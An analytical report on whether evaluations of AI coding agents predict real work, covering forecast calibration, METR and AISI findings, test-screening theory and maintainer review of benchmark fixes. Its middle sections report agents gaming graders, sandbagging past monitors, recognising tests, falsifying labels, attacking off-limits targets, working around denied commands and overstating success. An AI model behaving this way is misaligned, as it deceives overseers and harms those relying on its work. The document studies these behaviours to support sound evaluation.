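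Agents that got an extra hour and instructions to validate every change against the same examples scored no better than those without the instructions. The firm should therefore keep some varied records hidden from the agent and use them to judge its work.

The forecasts were still useful for ranking. Choosing one of a model's eight attempts by its forecast gave 41% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given, compared with 50% for choosing by the visible score. Because these forecasts came after the work, they can help a firm choose between finished attempts but not decide whether to delegate the task.

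### When to route or refuse a task

The firm should give a task to the agent if its corrected forecast is at least the required success rate. Suppose it has 100 separate tables, and the agent would succeed on 80 of them. The required rate is 82%, so without a forecast the firm would use its engineer for all of them, for a total gain of $40,000. Now suppose a forecast marks 30 tables as doubtful, and the firm gives only those to the engineer:

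| AUROC of the forecast | Agent's success rate on its 70 tables | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | $36,500 |
| 0.63 | 86% | $48,500 |
| 0.72 | 90% | $57,500 |

Even a fairly weak forecast can be valuable when the agent's average is close to the required rate. But if an undetected failure cost $20,000, the required rate would be 97.4%. A forecast with an AUROC of 0.88 would raise the agent's success rate on its 70 tables to only 97.1%, so the firm would have to give the agent fewer tables or none.

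When an agent forecasts a low chance of success, it is reasonable to refuse the task or look at it more closely. Across all of Kaddour and colleagues' methods, agents gave forecasts below 30% for only 11% of successes, so a firm that refused tasks with such low forecasts would lose little good work. But 62% of failures had forecasts of at least 70%, so the firm would still miss most failures, and a high forecast is not enough to justify delegating.

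Uncorrected forecasts are especially risky for choosing between agents, because the most overconfident agent tends to be chosen. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts of success before starting averaged 99%, so it would have received nearly every task despite having the lowest success rate. Asking all three models wouldn't have solved the problem, because they agreed beforehand on 87% of the tasks about whether a fix would pass, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

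To correct an agent's forecasts, the firm needs to compare them with results on its own jobs. It can ask for a forecast before each trial job with little extra effort, but a 20-job trial with four failures gives very little information about how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. Even with 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts before starting ran from 0.50 to 0.75. The firm could collect more forecasts from archived jobs, as long as the agent can't see how they turned out. Any correction also assumes that the agent reports its confidence in the same way during the trial and in real work, and doesn't deliberately understate its chances.

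## Agents that behave differently when tested

A trial is informative only if the agent works in it much as it will on the job. An agent can score above its true ability by gaming the test (passing the grader without doing the work) or below it by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It can also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Gaming and sandbagging distort the evidence about what an agent can do, while evaluation awareness mostly distorts the evidence about what it is inclined to do, such as whether it would use an administrator's password it was not given.

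### Passing without doing the work

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these runs:

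| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

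For a principal who needs finished work, counting cheating as failure is usually best, because a cheated result is rarely usable. This may understate the agent's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it found no shortcut. Excluding the runs with cheating gives the success rate when the agent doesn't cheat. But agents may cheat mostly on tasks they can't otherwise do, so the remaining runs can overstate their ability, and excluding runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success makes sense only if the same shortcut would be acceptable on the real job, and the migration has no hidden answer to extract.

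Suppose an agent does 12 of 20 trial jobs properly, fails four, and passes four by gaming the firm's checks. Its success rate is 60% if the gamed jobs count as failures, 75% if they are excluded, and 80% if they count as successes. Even 60% may be too optimistic for the firm's decision, because gamed work is also harder to catch. At the earlier prices, with a $100 review that catches 80% of failures, delegating a table would be worth $290 if the review caught gamed work as often as other failures, but the firm would lose $30 a table if the review never caught gamed work.

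Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes on cybersecurity tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and puts GPT-5.6 Sol's rate at 12.6%. AISI counts any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to achieve the task's goal as cheating. METR believes the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats, so a firm should run its trial with the instructions it plans to use.

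### Failing on purpose

If an agent sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, on a hiring test, the firm gives the job to its engineer and misses the savings. Sandbagging is more dangerous when a low score would reassure the firm. For example, the firm might test whether an agent can get past its access controls, see it fail, and connect it to the whole network. If the agent failed on purpose, the firm has taken a much bigger risk than it realises.

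OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform, or sandbag, without being caught by monitors designed to detect it. OpenAI's testers had instructed the model to do this, so the result shows that Astra can sandbag but not how often it would choose to. In a separate test by AISI, Astra never sabotaged AI safety research when nobody had asked it to.

Testers who see only an agent's actions may be unable to tell deliberate failure from honest failure. The agent's written reasoning may reveal the difference, but OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. A firm can at least compare an agent's results on similar tasks. If the agent easily writes a hard conversion script but fails at a simpler one, the firm should find out why before treating the failure as a limit on the agent's ability.

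### Recognising a test

OpenAI estimated how Astra would behave in use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra produced a new final turn for each earlier conversation, while another model simulated the tool responses. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original conversations, which came from several models, was 0.76%.

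Rates of evaluation awareness are much higher in tests built to tempt a model into misconduct. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found it in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the second-highest setting was 27.7%. The trend seems to be continuing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes an OpenAI system card that reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

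These figures count only awareness that a model states. A model might also recognise a test without saying so, or mention the test and then act as it would have anyway. OpenAI checked whether awareness could explain why Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol by looking only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, which suggests that most of the improvement didn't depend on stated awareness.

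In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them. OpenAI similarly compares tests in which a model reasons about its grading to contaminated tests.

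### Tests that look like the job

Suppose an agent will have access to customer records. A well-behaved agent would save the firm $5,000, and one that misused the records would cost it $10,000. The firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is misaligned. If a misaligned agent can tell a test from real work and misuses the records only in real work, every agent passes the test. The test is then worthless, because the firm should still think there is a 20% chance that an agent that passed is misaligned.

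Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model an agent that can't tell a test from the real job. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and it faces the same choice between a good and a bad action in each of N tests and on the real job. The principal gains G from a good action on the real job and loses 1 from a bad one. An aligned agent has the same payoffs as the principal. A misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal doesn't deploy the agent, both get nothing.

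The principal also gives the agent imperfect recall, for example by starting every run from an identical copy with no memory of the others. The agent knows the rules but not whether the current run is a test. A misaligned agent therefore can't plan to behave in the tests and misbehave later. It can only choose a probability p of taking the good action each time. If the principal deploys it only after N good results, its expected payoff is

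pᴺ[(1 − p)R − p].

An agent that always misbehaves is never deployed, and one that always behaves gets a job it dislikes doing. The best choice is in between:

p* = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

In the firm's case, G is 0.5 if the unit is $10,000. Let R be 1. Ignoring the cost of the tests, the results are:

| Tests | Chance a misaligned agent behaves each time | Chance it passes every test | Chance a passing agent is misaligned | Firm's expected gain |
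|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | No tests to fail | 20% | $2,000 |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 5.9% | $3,688 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 2.7% | $3,889 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 0.3% | $3,991 |

If the firm could see which agents were aligned and deploy only those, it would gain $4,000 on average. With five tests, it gains almost that much. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect. The tests also have a disciplining effect, because the rare misaligned agent that passes all five still behaves well on the real job 42% of the time.

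A firm can sometimes gain more by inducing misaligned agents to behave well than by screening them out. Suppose R is 4, so a misaligned agent is much keener to be deployed. It is then willing to behave well up to 80% of the time (R/(R + 1)), while the firm breaks even on an agent that behaves well two thirds of the time (1/(G + 1)). The firm can run many tests and set the pass mark slightly below 80%. A misaligned agent will do just enough to pass, and the firm will gain about $2,000 from deploying it. Including aligned agents, the average gain approaches $4,400, which is more than the firm would get by rejecting every misaligned agent.

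That arrangement works only if the firm can commit to its rule. Once a misaligned agent has become worth deploying, the firm has no reason to reject it for failing the tests. The agent can foresee this, so it stops behaving well. Without commitment, the firm can earn at most the $4,000 it would get from perfect screening, though five tests are enough to reach that when R is 4. When R is 1, an agent that fails a test is certainly misaligned and not worth deploying, so the firm will reject it even without commitment. Screening therefore still works, as long as the firm runs enough tests.

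The firm could instead let the agent remember earlier runs but choose the number of tests at random. This also works if the firm can commit to its testing plan, but otherwise the tests become useless. If the agent reaches the last round the firm might use, it knows that this is the real job and misbehaves. The firm expects this, so it won't deploy the agent in that round unless it would have been willing to deploy it untested. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, which leaves the firm with $2,000 again.

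### Can an agent tell the difference?

Chen and colleagues show that tests can expose misaligned agents without being perfect copies of the job, as long as there are enough tests and every clue an agent might see on the real job also appears in some of them. In the example with R = 1, if a misaligned agent recognises half the tests with certainty, about the rate Apollo found, and can't tell the other half from real work, it passes five tests 9.5% of the time instead of 1.3%, and ten tests 2.2% of the time. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it passes five of them 59% of the time.

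Running more tests doesn't help if real work has a feature that none of the tests have. For instance, if no test included a convincing reply to the agent's emails, a misaligned agent could behave well until a real customer replied.

The evidence on how well testers can imitate real work is mixed. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol an original coding run and Astra's simulated one, and Sol mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. Guessing would have given an error rate of 50%, so the imitation was quite good. OpenAI could restore the files and earlier conversation for these tasks, which is harder to do for a week's work across several live systems. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies.

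Agents can also mistake a real environment for a test, and believing they are in a test doesn't necessarily make them behave better. OpenAI's system card notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their scope. The programmer Simon Willison describes an AISI test that deliberately gave agents access to the open internet, where they attacked real targets. Most of the incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, and a few involved GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new".

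The firm can meet some of the theory's conditions more easily than others. It can clear the agent's memory between runs, though it needs to check whether the harness saves notes. It can replay old jobs with their original clutter, but two-year-old dates might reveal to the agent that the work is already finished. Chen and colleagues assume that the principal can always tell good conduct from bad in a test, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic for work that requires long-term planning.

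Their misaligned agent has a fixed goal and plans carefully to achieve it. OpenAI attributes most of the misbehaviour it sees in coding to a simpler combination of eagerness to finish the task and too broad an interpretation of what the user has allowed. Such an agent has no particular reason to hide its conduct, so an ordinary test with a tempting shortcut may be enough to reveal the misbehaviour.

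### Limiting what a bad agent can do

If a firm can't make its tests convincing, it can limit the agent's influence instead. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a designer who doesn't know whether an AI system wants to help or hurt. The AI predicts which patients need a treatment. The designer decides how much information about the patients to give it, and follows its advice as long as that advice agrees with the known data.

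Checking an AI's claims against known data isn't enough by itself. Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment, and the AI receives an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. Everyone in the smaller group actually needs treatment, and nobody in the larger group does. A misaligned AI can claim that two thirds of the larger group need it and nobody in the smaller group does. That claim also implies that 40% of patients need treatment overall, so it passes the check. For every 100 patients, the designer then treats the 60 who don't need it, when honest advice would have led to treating the 40 who do.

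The designer can reduce the damage from a misaligned AI by providing an attribute that picks out only a small group. If 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute separates 1% of patients from the rest, a misaligned AI can cause at most 1% of patients to be mistreated, but an aligned AI can also help at most 1%. With full discretion, an aligned AI could identify all 25%, but a misaligned one could lead the designer to treat the wrong 25%.

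Fudenberg and Liang's approach, which they describe as complementary to that of Chen and colleagues, doesn't depend on finding out which type of AI the designer has, so it works even if the AI recognises every test. The drawback is that a good AI does less good. When fewer than a third or more than two thirds of patients need treatment, more discretion improves the best case and worsens the worst case at a constant rate. A designer who simply weights the two cases should therefore choose full discretion or none, while a designer with a strict limit on acceptable harm would choose an intermediate level.

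The model covers an AI that gives advice, but the agent in the migration changes the database itself, so the firm would need to restrict what the agent can write as well as what it can read. Giving it one table and a separate copy to work on limits the damage in a similar way, whatever its disposition.

### More able, but not always better behaved

Tests of GPT-6 Astra show why a firm needs separate evidence of what an agent can do and what it tends to do. In September 2026, AISI published results from simulated cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. AISI was testing whether the model would attack outside targets to get the answer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code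 in software that others rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. The attacks affected no real systems, and the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

OpenAI's own tests, also without the usual safeguards, give Astra a much better character:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: solves AISI's simulated company network | No completed runs | Every completed run |
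| Tries to get round a denied command | 5% | 0% |
| Works around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks an off-limits service planted by the testers | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completes a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row comes from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which adds that the network had automated protection but no human defenders. Astra behaved better than Sol when it met a clear barrier or a planted temptation, but worse when the task's limits were vague. Differences in ability may explain part of the last row, since a supply-chain attack takes considerable skill and a weaker model might try one and fail. A less able agent's clean record would then be weak evidence of its disposition.

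Astra often asked for permission before taking such actions, which the two older models never did. But it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably nobody had read the request. A firm that relies on its agent to ask before acting should make sure that a person answers its requests.

On the day AISI published these results, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*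 (Rai, 2026) reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty as a trade-off. Persistence helps an agent finish a migration when a table won't load, but it can also lead the agent to try the administrator's password. A benchmark that scores only finished work would have given GPT-6.1 Astra credit for its persistence without showing why OpenAI held it back.

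### How common is misconduct?

Most agents do most of their work without anything like this happening. The best evidence is OpenAI's set of 54,218 replayed tasks. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 tasks (0.063%) for Astra and 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. It flagged neither model in the most severe category, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. Milder problems, including overstated claims of success, were much more common and affected 13.62% of Astra's tasks.

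At a rate of 0.063% per turn, a job with 100 turns would have about a 6% chance of at least one serious incident, if the risk compounds as in the simple model for linked tables. The true figure could be lower or higher. The replayed tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns that outside use may differ.

The monitor may also miss some misconduct, because it relies on the model's reasoning and Astra's reasoning is less revealing than that of earlier models. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice more worrying tendencies too. METR could become more concerned if future models show far fewer signs of misconduct, because those models might have learned to avoid detection.

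A firm can't settle the question with its own trial. In 20 tasks like the replayed ones, it would have only about a 1% chance of seeing a serious incident at Astra's rate. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate was no higher than Astra's, it would need nearly 4,800 tasks without an incident. It can learn more from a few jobs designed to tempt the agent, such as one with a locked table and a password left where the agent can find it. A failure on such a job would be stronger evidence than a pass, since an agent that passed might have recognised the test.

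The worst results come from hard tasks on which honest attempts keep failing, so the low overall rate is more reassuring for routine work than for a long migration with many obstacles. Clear instructions seem to help a great deal. OpenAI's system card reports AISI results in which Astra's out-of-scope attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500 when the instructions more explicitly prohibited internet use. Before the migration, the firm should therefore list the systems and passwords the agent may use, and state that it may use nothing else.

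## How well test results have predicted performance in use

Predictive validity is how well a test result predicts performance in the work the test is meant to represent. Measuring it requires testing agents, giving the same agents real work, and comparing the results. Most available comparisons cover software and AI research, so they are only indirect evidence about other kinds of work.

A test can get the level of success wrong and still put agents in the right order, or the reverse. Suppose three agents take a benchmark and then do real work:

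| | Agent X | Agent Y | Agent Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Success in use, case A | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| Success in use, case B | 70% | 80% | 90% |

In case A, the benchmark ranks the agents correctly but every agent's score is 30 points too high. In case B, the average score is exactly right, but a firm that picked the top scorer would get the worst agent. A firm needs the right order to draw up a shortlist and the right level to decide whether an agent meets its required 82%. An error in level is easy to correct if it is always the same size, as in case A.

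### Passing the tests and passing review

In a March 2026 study, METR measured how often software projects' maintainers would accept code that had passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The agents ran in Epoch AI's harness and used GPT-5 or one of four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

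The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged into their main code. METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each fix, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. Because the projects had previously accepted all 47, METR treats 68% as a full score and divides the agents' merge rates by it. A model with a merge rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

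On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's own pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps together imply these averages:

| Standard | Share of problems solved |
|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 58% |
| Maintainers' decision, adjusted | 33% |
| Maintainers' decision, unadjusted | 23% |

The maintainers would therefore have merged about 40% of the fixes that passed the tests, or nearly 60% after the adjustment. Some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The gap doesn't seem to come from maintainers being picky about final details, because it was about as large when METR also counted fixes that were more than 80% of the way to being acceptable.

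METR assumed that the maintainers would have rejected every fix that failed the tests. This assumption could have understated the agents' performance, because OpenAI's audit found many SWE-bench tests that reject valid fixes. But when the maintainers reviewed some failed fixes for 27 problems, they found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would usually revise a change after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The maintainers worked without their projects' usual automated checks, and they might have recognised the human fixes, which were already public. METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

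Newer models may do better, but the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year. METR considers this weak evidence. The estimate falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the analysis includes only models that led the benchmark on release.

If the firm had graded its 20-job trial with a script instead of a reviewer, an agent that passed would seem to have an 88.5% chance of success on its next job. But if a reviewer would have rejected half of the jobs the script passed, the true chance would be about 44%. At the earlier prices, and without review, the firm would expect to gain about $605 a table but would lose about $720.

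This example is pessimistic because it treats every rejected job as an undetected failure that costs $2,000, although an untidy script does much less harm than a wrongly attached order. The reviewer might also be just as strict with people. If the firm's engineers did acceptable work only 68% of the time, the agent's required success rate would fall to about 50%. The agent's comparable unadjusted rate is 40% of 88.5%, or about 35%, which is still too low. If a firm's own reviewer judged the trial, the result already includes these failures, and discounting it again would count them twice.

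The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, even though the same five models did the work, so halving every automated score wouldn't be a reliable correction. A firm that applied the scikit-learn discount to pytest would have badly overestimated the agents' work. The problems were also small, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average. A week-long migration gives a reviewer far more to object to.

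### Whether the best scorer stays the best

METR also converted both sets of results into 50% time horizons, which gives a rough check on the ranking:

| Model | Horizon by hidden tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
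| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first on both the tests and the maintainers' decisions, but GPT-5 fell from second on the tests to joint last on the maintainers' decisions. METR found GPT-5's code substantially weaker in quality than the Claude models' code. Of the ten pairs of models, six ranked in the same order on both measures, three ranked in the opposite order, and one was tied on the maintainers' decisions. A firm that used the tests to pick one model would have chosen the best of the five, but a firm that shortlisted the top two would have included one of the weakest.

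Five models are too few to show how well the benchmark ranks agents in general. METR warns that these horizons are also unstable because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so a two-minute difference may be due to chance. METR doesn't advise against using benchmarks to compare models.

Small leads may mean little even on the benchmark itself. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, compared with about six for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range that includes GPT-5.2's estimate.

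*AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared agents' benchmark scores with how widely people seem to use them, based on public data such as downloads. Across 50 agents, the rank correlation was only 0.05. But adoption is a poor measure of performance, since it also depends on price, documentation and how well a tool works with others. The data also have large gaps. The study assumes a score of 50% for any agent with no published benchmark score, and it gives OpenAI's Codex an adoption score of zero because Codex had no public repository, package or extension to count.

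Gao and colleagues also rank agents by a composite of benchmark scores, adoption, online sentiment and project health. For the 11 agents with SWE-bench scores, this ranking had a correlation of 0.25 with the benchmark ranking. That figure can't show whether benchmarks predict performance in use, because the composite doesn't measure it and 11 agents are very few.

The researchers put more weight on a test with 35 agents, in which benchmark scores combined with online sentiment correlated at 0.52 with the number of GitHub stars on an agent's project. This is slight evidence that developers prefer agents that score well, but the sentiment data may account for much of the correlation.

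### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified's problems on their own. METR and other experts were therefore surprised when AI tools slowed down 16 experienced open-source developers in a METR trial. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. The tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to an update to the trial (METR, 2026).

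The trial measured people working with AI tools, so it doesn't give a success rate for delegated work. It does show that a respectable benchmark score didn't guarantee that the tools would save time. Some of the difference may come from the extra work needed to make code that passes tests acceptable, and METR says its study of maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with newer tools. For the ten original developers who took part again, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

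METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did held back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. It thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it can't say by how much.

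In the original trial, developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. In a note on how it communicates its research, METR (2025) calls people's poor estimates of the speed-up a much more robust finding than the slowdown itself. Staff members' impression that an agent saves them time therefore doesn't confirm a good test result.

A later survey suggests that workers' impressions of how much AI helps them are still hard to trust. When METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference may arise partly because people used AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven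 people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover work that staff wanted done anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how often coding agents succeeded at tasks the company's researchers gave them between January and July. An AI classifier judged the outcomes and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose over the period, but more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

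In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates from these results that agents completed 86% of tasks shorter than 15 minutes without help, and that their success rate fell to 80% at about 15 minutes. He compares this with METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview, the task length at which it is estimated to succeed 80% of the time, which was about three hours. Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ.

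The success rates mentioned earlier, 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight, are OpenAI's estimates for unaided work in October. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the March rates at 23% and 13%. Even in October, a firm that read an 80% horizon of three hours as a forecast for its own three-hour jobs would have been far too optimistic if its work was like OpenAI's.

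In his November article, Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which published a similar chart. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmarks imply horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Those multiples probably overstate how inaccurate the benchmarks are. Naam infers the benchmark horizons from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, because METR hasn't measured them directly. METR's task lengths are also based on how long generally skilled people take, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on such experts and the full factor of ten applies, the 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold.

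The gap between test and use also looks much smaller at a 50% success rate than at the higher rates most principals need. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range, gives an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes but a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating counted as failure, was 11.3 hours, about five times as long. METR's estimate is shaky, however, and OpenAI's researchers may have been using other models by October.

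OpenAI's September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would make agents look better if they failed many of those tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate. If researchers learn what agents are good at and delegate more of those tasks, the success rate will rise even if the agents haven't changed. Researchers may also start delegating harder work, which would lower it.

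The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An overall score of about 50% could be roughly right for OpenAI's research as a whole but a poor forecast for most of these tasks.

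### Clean tests and messy work

Benchmark scores tend to be too high partly because the tasks differ from real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of these differences for its original tasks. An automatic grader could score all of them, none involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few heavily penalized a single mistake. The migration differs from these tasks especially in how heavily it penalizes a single mistake.

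Lee adds that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. What needs doing may be unclear at first, the goals may change, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is good.

Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Even if he is right, the benchmark may still help a principal with the narrower question of how agents compare on similar software tasks. It is much less useful for judging other kinds of work.

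METR has since added more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update by Kinniment and colleagues included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although some of their other abilities were still improving exponentially. Anyone who wants an agent to choose a research direction should therefore put little weight on its programming scores.

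Running a business is another test of messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses vending-machine simulators, as well as a real shop and café where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The article treats the size and nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the biggest unresolved questions in forecasting advanced AI.

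Comparing an agent's profit in a simulated shop with its profit in a real one could show unusually directly how well the simulation predicts performance in use, because the job and the measure are the same. The agent version and harness would also have to be the same, and the comparison would need several real shops, because one shop's profit could depend heavily on location or luck.

### When a test understates an agent

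Most benchmarks test agents without human help, but many people will work alongside their agents. More than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. Some of those tasks would have succeeded anyway, so the interventions may not have doubled the success rate. But a test that allows no feedback can seriously underrate an agent whose user is willing to correct it.

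Suppose an agent working alone moves only 44% of tables correctly, and $100 of an engineer's help raises this to 88%. At the earlier prices and with no later review, delegating a table with that help would be worth $490, compared with $400 for giving it to the engineer. The firm would have rejected this agent if it had looked only at the unaided result.

The harness in a benchmark may also be worse than the one a customer uses. METR notes that the Epoch AI scores in its study of maintainers tended to be lower than those the model developers reported. It guesses that a better harness would have raised the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates by similar amounts. If so, the benchmark understated what the agents could do but didn't exaggerate the gap between test scores and acceptance rates.

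OpenAI's researchers value their agents more than one might expect from the agents' unaided success rates. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. In another survey, the median amount respondents would give up to keep coding agents for three months was 30% of their team's computing power or, alternatively, 40% of its staff.

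The researchers were answering hypothetical questions, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's trial did. The researchers also work at the company that makes the agents. But their preferences could be reasonable even if agents fail at more than half of the longer tasks, because it may be easy to discard a failed attempt and try again. By October, the median researcher's agents were using $2,400 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's list prices, so few others who delegate tasks to agents could afford to try as often.

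### Ability, reliability, disposition and fit

The evidence that test results predict performance in use is strongest for ability. OpenAI's agents became more successful at real research tasks while newer models were also scoring higher on benchmarks. In METR's study, the maintainers preferred Claude Sonnet 4.5's work to that of the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also scored lower on the tests. A large lead on a relevant benchmark is therefore a reasonable basis for shortlisting an agent, but the score is usually too high to use as an estimate of its success rate on unsupervised work.

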